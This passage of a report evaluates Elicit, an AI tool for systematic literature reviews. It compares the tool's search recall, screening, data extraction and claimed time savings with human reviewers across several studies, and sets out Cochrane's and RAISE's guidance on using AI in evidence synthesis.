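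Elicit's Research Agent, launched in August 2026, chooses its own steps. It can search papers, patents, regulatory databases, the web and a company's internal files, and can produce reports, slides and data analyses. According to Elicit, users can follow its reasoning and methods as it works and check every claim using sentence-level citations.

Watching an agent work gives a user less control than editing each intermediate step, and it may also show the user less. The review workflow applies the same questions to every paper, so a gap appears as an empty cell or a missing verdict. An agent may read one paper closely, skim another and drop a third, and the user cannot tell from the citations in its report what it dropped. Like any chain of thought, the reasoning it displays may also leave out something that influenced the agent.

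In September 2026, Elicit added Routines, which have the agent repeat a task every day or week. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) gives the example of a summary of CAR-T therapies, which use modified immune cells to treat disease. Every Monday, the agent looks for new evidence, updates the summary with findings that change the current understanding, and reports what changed, with links to the sources. The user can edit the instructions before the Routine starts and open each session afterward to inspect the sources.

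The agent also has to decide which new papers do not change the overall findings, and someone who reads only the weekly report may never learn about those papers. A user could ask for a list of every paper the agent considered, with its reason for leaving any out. This would restore much of the record that the screening stage produces.

Teams can also restrict how the agent works. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) describes reusable workflows, called Skills, that a team writes for the agent, and shared sessions with a full edit history. The history can show when a conclusion changed, but a reader still has to judge whether the evidence justified the change.

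Elicit still offers the fixed review workflow alongside the newer option. The fixed workflow is easier to check when a question requires a defensible list of included and excluded studies.

### What searches miss

Automated search tools have done poorly in most published tests. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) summarizes a continually updated review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. As of its last search in October 2025, the review had found 18 studies of 22 search tools. Compared with searches designed by people, the tools had a median recall of 17% and a median precision of 7%. Recall ranged from 0% to 97%, so a particular tool's recall may be far from the median.

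Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested the review mode of Elicit Pro in February and March 2025 using four completed reviews. Two came from Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews of health research. The others were a review of existing reviews and a scoping review, which maps the research on a topic.

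They turned each review's question into an Elicit query and adjusted the screening criteria to match the original ones. Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant and screened their titles and abstracts. The table shows what happened to the publications that the original reviews had included:

| Review | Included publications | Missed by the search | Rejected in screening | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
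| Harms of vaping | 56 | 31 | 11 | 14 |
| Physical activity programs | 50 | 27 | 11 | 12 |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 12 | 4 | 32 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| All | 195 | 91 | 34 | 70 |

Elicit's search found 104 of the 195 publications, or 53%. Of the 91 it missed, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the database it searched, so most of the misses came from how Elicit selected its 500 papers rather than from gaps in the database.

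Elicit also found 11 eligible publications that the original teams had missed. Four were fertility-treatment trials not indexed in MEDLINE or Embase, two of the main medical databases. With these 11 included, Lau and Golder put Elicit's average recall after screening at 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. The comparison favors the original searches because most of the reference list consists of papers those searches had found.

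The reported precision figures, 41.8% for Elicit and 7.55% for the original searches, are also hard to compare because they are shares of eligible papers at different stages. Elicit's figure covers only the papers left after screening, while the other covers all the papers that people had to screen. Before screening, at least 115 of Elicit's 2,000 papers were eligible, or about 6%, which is close to the original searches' average.

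Companies testing newer versions of Elicit have reported much higher recall. In November 2026, Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues presented results from Pfizer and Elicit in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*. They used the titles of 888 Cochrane reviews as semantic searches and found an average of 95.0% of the studies those reviews included.

In July 2026, Elicit ran another test of its own tool, using 5,486 questions from BioASQ, a benchmark in which biomedical experts list enough papers to answer each question. Elicit's first 200 results contained an average of 70.8% of those papers, the highest of the six systems tested. The next highest was 63.0%. The experts' lists were not exhaustive, so the test did not measure what share of all relevant papers Elicit found.

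Several differences could explain why Tang and colleagues found 95% and Lau and Golder found 53%. Elicit had changed between the two studies. Tang and colleagues counted only studies with a DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, which probably excluded some hard-to-find reports and unpublished trials. They also did not report how many papers each search returned, and a longer list can only raise recall. The type of review explains only a little of the gap, because Elicit's search found only 56 of 89 publications (63%) on the two Cochrane reviews in the independent test.

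Recall for some reviews can also be much lower than the 95% average. Tang and colleagues reported full recall for most of the reviews. If 60% had full recall, the rest would have averaged 87.5%, and someone starting a new review can't know which group it will fall into.

Repeated searches may also give different results. Tay, a librarian, explains in *Better AI Search Rubrics* that people doing a systematic review need to know whether they can repeat a search, while this may matter much less for an undergraduate essay. Lau and Golder found Elicit's selection of 500 papers less transparent and reproducible than an ordinary database search. But they reported only one search for each review, so their results do not show how much the selection would vary between repeated searches.

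Researchers could measure how consistent a literature-search tool is by running the same query ten times and recording which relevant papers appear in every list. Recall alone would not show whether the lists match, since two searches can each find 90% of the relevant papers and miss different ones.

### What screening discards

Lau and Golder found that Elicit's screening rejected 34 of the 104 relevant publications its search had found, keeping only 67%. It often rejected a paper because a detail was unclear, such as the participants' ages or whether the study took place in the UK. A cautious reviewer would keep such a paper until someone had read the full text.

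Other errors had simpler causes. Elicit rejected one study of breast reconstruction that met every criterion, because its score was 4.8 and the automatic cutoff required more than 4.8. It also accepted nine papers from before 2015, which the criteria excluded and ordinary code could have filtered out reliably.

Elicit showed its verdict on every criterion, so a user could have found these errors. But it rejected 1,809 papers across the four reviews, and reading through them all would remove much of the benefit of automatic screening. A reviewer could start with papers just below the cutoff and those rejected for missing information.

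Company-run tests again gave better results. Elicit reported in 2025 that its screening kept 94% of the relevant papers. Tang and colleagues used newer models and reported 96.9% for abstracts and 99.5% for full texts. The abstract test used 931 relevant and 5,162 irrelevant papers from 108 reviews. The full-text test was smaller, with 377 papers from 74 reviews.

People miss papers too. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, cite an estimate that one person screening abstracts has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. They suggest that AI could act as a second reviewer. Suppose the tool misses 5% of relevant papers and the team keeps every paper that either the person or the tool accepts. If their errors are independent, together they miss:

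0.13 × 0.05 = 0.0065, or 0.65%

The real figure would probably be higher, because vague abstracts can mislead both of them.

Screening also has to remove irrelevant papers. In the test by Tang and colleagues, 70.1% of the abstracts that Elicit accepted were relevant, but that share would be lower in a review with fewer relevant papers. In the test, 15% of all abstracts were relevant, compared with only 41 of 6,308 records in the original breast reconstruction review. With the same error rates, Elicit would accept about 40 of those 41 and about 470 irrelevant ones, so only 8% of the accepted papers would be relevant. The team would still have far fewer papers to read in full.

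### How losses add up

A study reaches the extraction stage only if the search finds it and the screening keeps it. Suppose a search finds 90% of the relevant studies and screening keeps 95% of those:

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

About 86% of the relevant studies remain before extraction begins. Out of 100 studies, 14 or 15 are missing, even though both stages look fairly accurate. The same calculation gives very different results for the two tests of Elicit:

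| Case | Found by search | Kept after abstracts | Kept after full texts | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 95% | Not included | 86% |
| Lau and Golder, early 2025, independent | 53% | 67% | Not tested | 36% |
| Tang and colleagues, 2026, company-run | 95.0% | 96.9% | 99.5% | 92% |

The last row combines results from different sets of papers, so it is only a rough estimate of what a complete run would keep. Search and screening errors may also be related, since a paper with an unusual title and a vague abstract may be hard both to find and to screen.

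How much missing studies affect a review's conclusion depends on which studies are missing. If a tool misses 14 of 100 similar trials at random, the estimated treatment effect becomes less precise but probably changes little. But if the missing trials appeared mainly in reports and small journals, and found less benefit than the others, the review would exaggerate the benefit. Recall is the same in both cases, so reviewers also need to look at what kinds of studies a tool tends to miss.

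Searching in more than one way reduces the number of missed studies. In the four reviews that Lau and Golder examined, the original searches and Elicit together found 206 eligible publications, compared with 195 for the original searches alone. They concluded that Elicit was a useful addition to traditional searching but not sensitive enough to replace it.

### Extraction by type of field

Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, uploaded 20 randomized trials to Elicit in August and September 2024. They compared its answers with summaries from a nursing database, where one trained reviewer had written each summary and another had checked it. The table gives the number of trials in each category:

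| Field | As complete as the reviewer's answer, or more so | Partly complete | Different or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Study objectives | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Outcome measured | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Number of participants | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Sample characteristics | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Intervention | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Effects of the intervention | 1 | 19 | 0 |

Elicit did best on study design, which usually has a short, standard answer. It did worst on the effects of the intervention, which a review needs most for its conclusion. Some of the difference may come from judgment, since two careful people can also choose different details to record. The version tested could not read figures, but Elicit's current workflow can.

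Only 6 of the 140 answers were different or wrong, while 64 were incomplete. A reader can check an answer against the linked passage, but may have to read the rest of the paper to find what the answer left out.

A test on four glaucoma reviews also found that missing information was more common than wrong information. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* reports that 51.4% of Elicit's 1,274 answers were accurate, 13.7% were correct but lacked necessary detail, 22.4% were missing, and 12.5% were wrong. ChatPDF, which answers questions about documents, was accurate more often (60.3%) but also wrong slightly more often (14.7%).

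In the company-run test by Tang and colleagues, extraction was 95.6% accurate on 319 tasks from 28 reviews. The tasks covered methods, participants and interventions, but not the trials' results, where Bianchi and colleagues had found the largest gaps. The test therefore does not show that a team can rely on extracted results for a meta-analysis.

Elicit also cites a randomized trial with 5,100 data points, in which 1.0% of its answers were hallucinations, about the same rate as for experienced reviewers. This is encouraging, but a hallucination rate doesn't measure how much a tool leaves out.

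### Distortions in the synthesis

Most tests of review tools cover search, screening or extraction, so much less is known about whether the tools' final conclusions are sound. The synthesis also depends on the earlier steps. If the extraction table contains only part of each trial's results, a report can match the table exactly and still misrepresent the evidence.

Counting papers instead of studies is another source of error. The 41 publications in the breast reconstruction review describe 35 studies. A tool that treats each publication as a separate study may count the same patients twice, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

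Elicit says its Research Agent can detect when several publications report on the same participants, and when a study followed people for a long time but measured the relevant outcome only in the first two weeks. Researchers could test this claim by planting such problems in a set of papers and counting how many the agent reports.

Elicit tested the agent's reasoning on BioDecisionBench, a benchmark it built around drug-development decisions. The agent's advice covered 76.7% of the key considerations, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 Max. This suggests that the agent is more thorough than a general model on these questions, but it still missed nearly a quarter of the considerations. The coverage score also doesn't show whether the agent weighed the considerations correctly.

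In the tests of other research systems described earlier, many claims were stronger or broader than the evidence warranted. An extraction table makes some of these claims easier to check. To check a claim that most trials showed a benefit, a reader can count the trials in the table, provided the results column is complete. The reader can then see whether the claim leaves out trials that showed no benefit or relies too heavily on a few small ones.

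### Time saved after checking

Elicit advertises that researchers report saving up to 80% of their time on systematic reviews. Lau and Golder also cite a company claim that it saves 16 hours per review. If both figures refer to the same work, that work took only 20 hours by hand. A whole systematic review usually takes 6 to 18 months, so the saving would apply to a small part of it.

A fair estimate has to include checking:

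time saved = manual time − (time to set up and run the tool + time to check and correct its answers)

Suppose extracting data from one paper takes 40 minutes by hand. If the tool needs almost no setup and checking its answers takes 25 minutes, the team saves 15 minutes, or about 38%. To save 80%, the team would have to check and correct everything in eight minutes.

Elicit argues that linking each answer to its source reduces the time reviewers spend checking answers, because otherwise they have to search the paper for every value. The links should help most when an answer is wrong, but they save less time when information is missing.

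*Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews* examined studies published since January 2025 and concluded that AI assistance made extraction more efficient, with accuracy comparable to people's. However, accuracy was only 37.0% to 66.7% in some tasks involving regulatory documents and clinical trials, and missing data and errors in complex outcomes remained common. Teams that extract such data will probably save less time because they have more to correct.

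Much less is known about how carefully researchers check these tools in everyday work. In a survey by the publisher Elsevier, 84% of researchers used AI and 22% trusted it, according to *How deep is your deep research*, a page promoting Elsevier's own research tool. These figures do not show whether researchers who distrust a tool check it more carefully.

*Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services* used Elicit to extract data from the papers it reviewed, and one of three reviewers then checked each item. One Elicit customer, an expert in review methods, described checking every data point in a rapid review of more than 100 studies in a day. In an eight-hour day, that would leave less than five minutes per study. Elicit chose to publish this example, so it may not be typical.

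Checking a completed table is different from extracting the data independently. In the experiments on shared subtasks, people who saw a model's answer first often failed to correct it when it was wrong. A review team could have someone extract data from a sample of papers without seeing the tool's answers. If this finds errors that the ordinary check missed, the tool saved time partly because reviewers accepted its mistakes.

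### What review organizations require

In November 2025, Cochrane and three other organizations that publish evidence reviews adopted a joint position on AI (Flemyng et al.). Authors may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the methods or integrity of their review. They must keep its use under human oversight and remain responsible for the result.

Authors also have to declare any AI that makes or suggests judgments, such as decisions about which studies to include, risk-of-bias ratings, data extraction and text about the strength of the evidence. They generally do not have to list AI that only improved spelling or grammar. A declaration should state the tool's name, version and date, what it did, why its use was justified, its limitations, and any financial interest the authors have in it. The version and date are especially important because a result from early 2025 may not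 apply to the same product a year later.

The decision to use AI belongs in the protocol, the plan a team writes before starting its review. If the tool has not been tested on similar reviews, the team may have to run a pilot, but a small pilot can give false reassurance. If a tool finds all of 20 known relevant studies, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, using a standard 95% confidence limit. The team would need about 60 known studies without a miss to bring that limit below 5%.

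More detailed guidance followed in March 2026 as part of a project called Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE). It sorts uses of AI into five categories, which Cochrane reproduces:

| Category | What it means for a review team |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | The team may use the output directly, if it accounts for limitations |
| Human verification required | Someone typically has to read all of the output and correct it where necessary |
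| Requires validation within the review | The team has to test the tool on its own review and find the performance adequate |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | The output may provide ideas or add to established methods, but not replace them |
| Not acceptable for use | The team should not rely on the output |

The guidance accepts search agents such as Undermind, Elicit and Asta Find Papers for exploring a topic but advises against using them in the formal search for evidence. This advice is consistent with the recall results and the difficulty of repeating an agent's search. It does not necessarily rule out Elicit's keyword searches, which users can document and rerun.

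Cochrane is also running its own study of review tools. In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner describes how Cochrane selected Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from 48 submissions. Elicit was on the shortlist of nine. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of the organizations he works with, owns a stake in Nested Knowledge. Cochrane stresses that its selection is not an endorsement.

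The study will compare manual, partly automated and fully automated work on updates of 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews. It covers abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. The researchers will measure the time from the start of a task to a checked result, so any time savings they report will account for the time spent checking. They will also run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether its recall changes.

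The researchers will stop testing a tool for screening if it keeps less than 80% of relevant papers, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that share is below 95%. Elicit's screening, which kept 67% in the early 2025 test, would have failed both rules. They will stop testing a tool for extraction if more than 3% of its answers contain major errors, meaning errors that could lead to wrong conclusions. Some of the thresholds come from *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025), which compared human-only extraction with human-checked extraction by Claude models in six ongoing reviews.

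Cochrane expected results in late 2026. They should give a much better estimate of the time saved and of how often serious errors remain after checking, but the study does not test search or synthesis.
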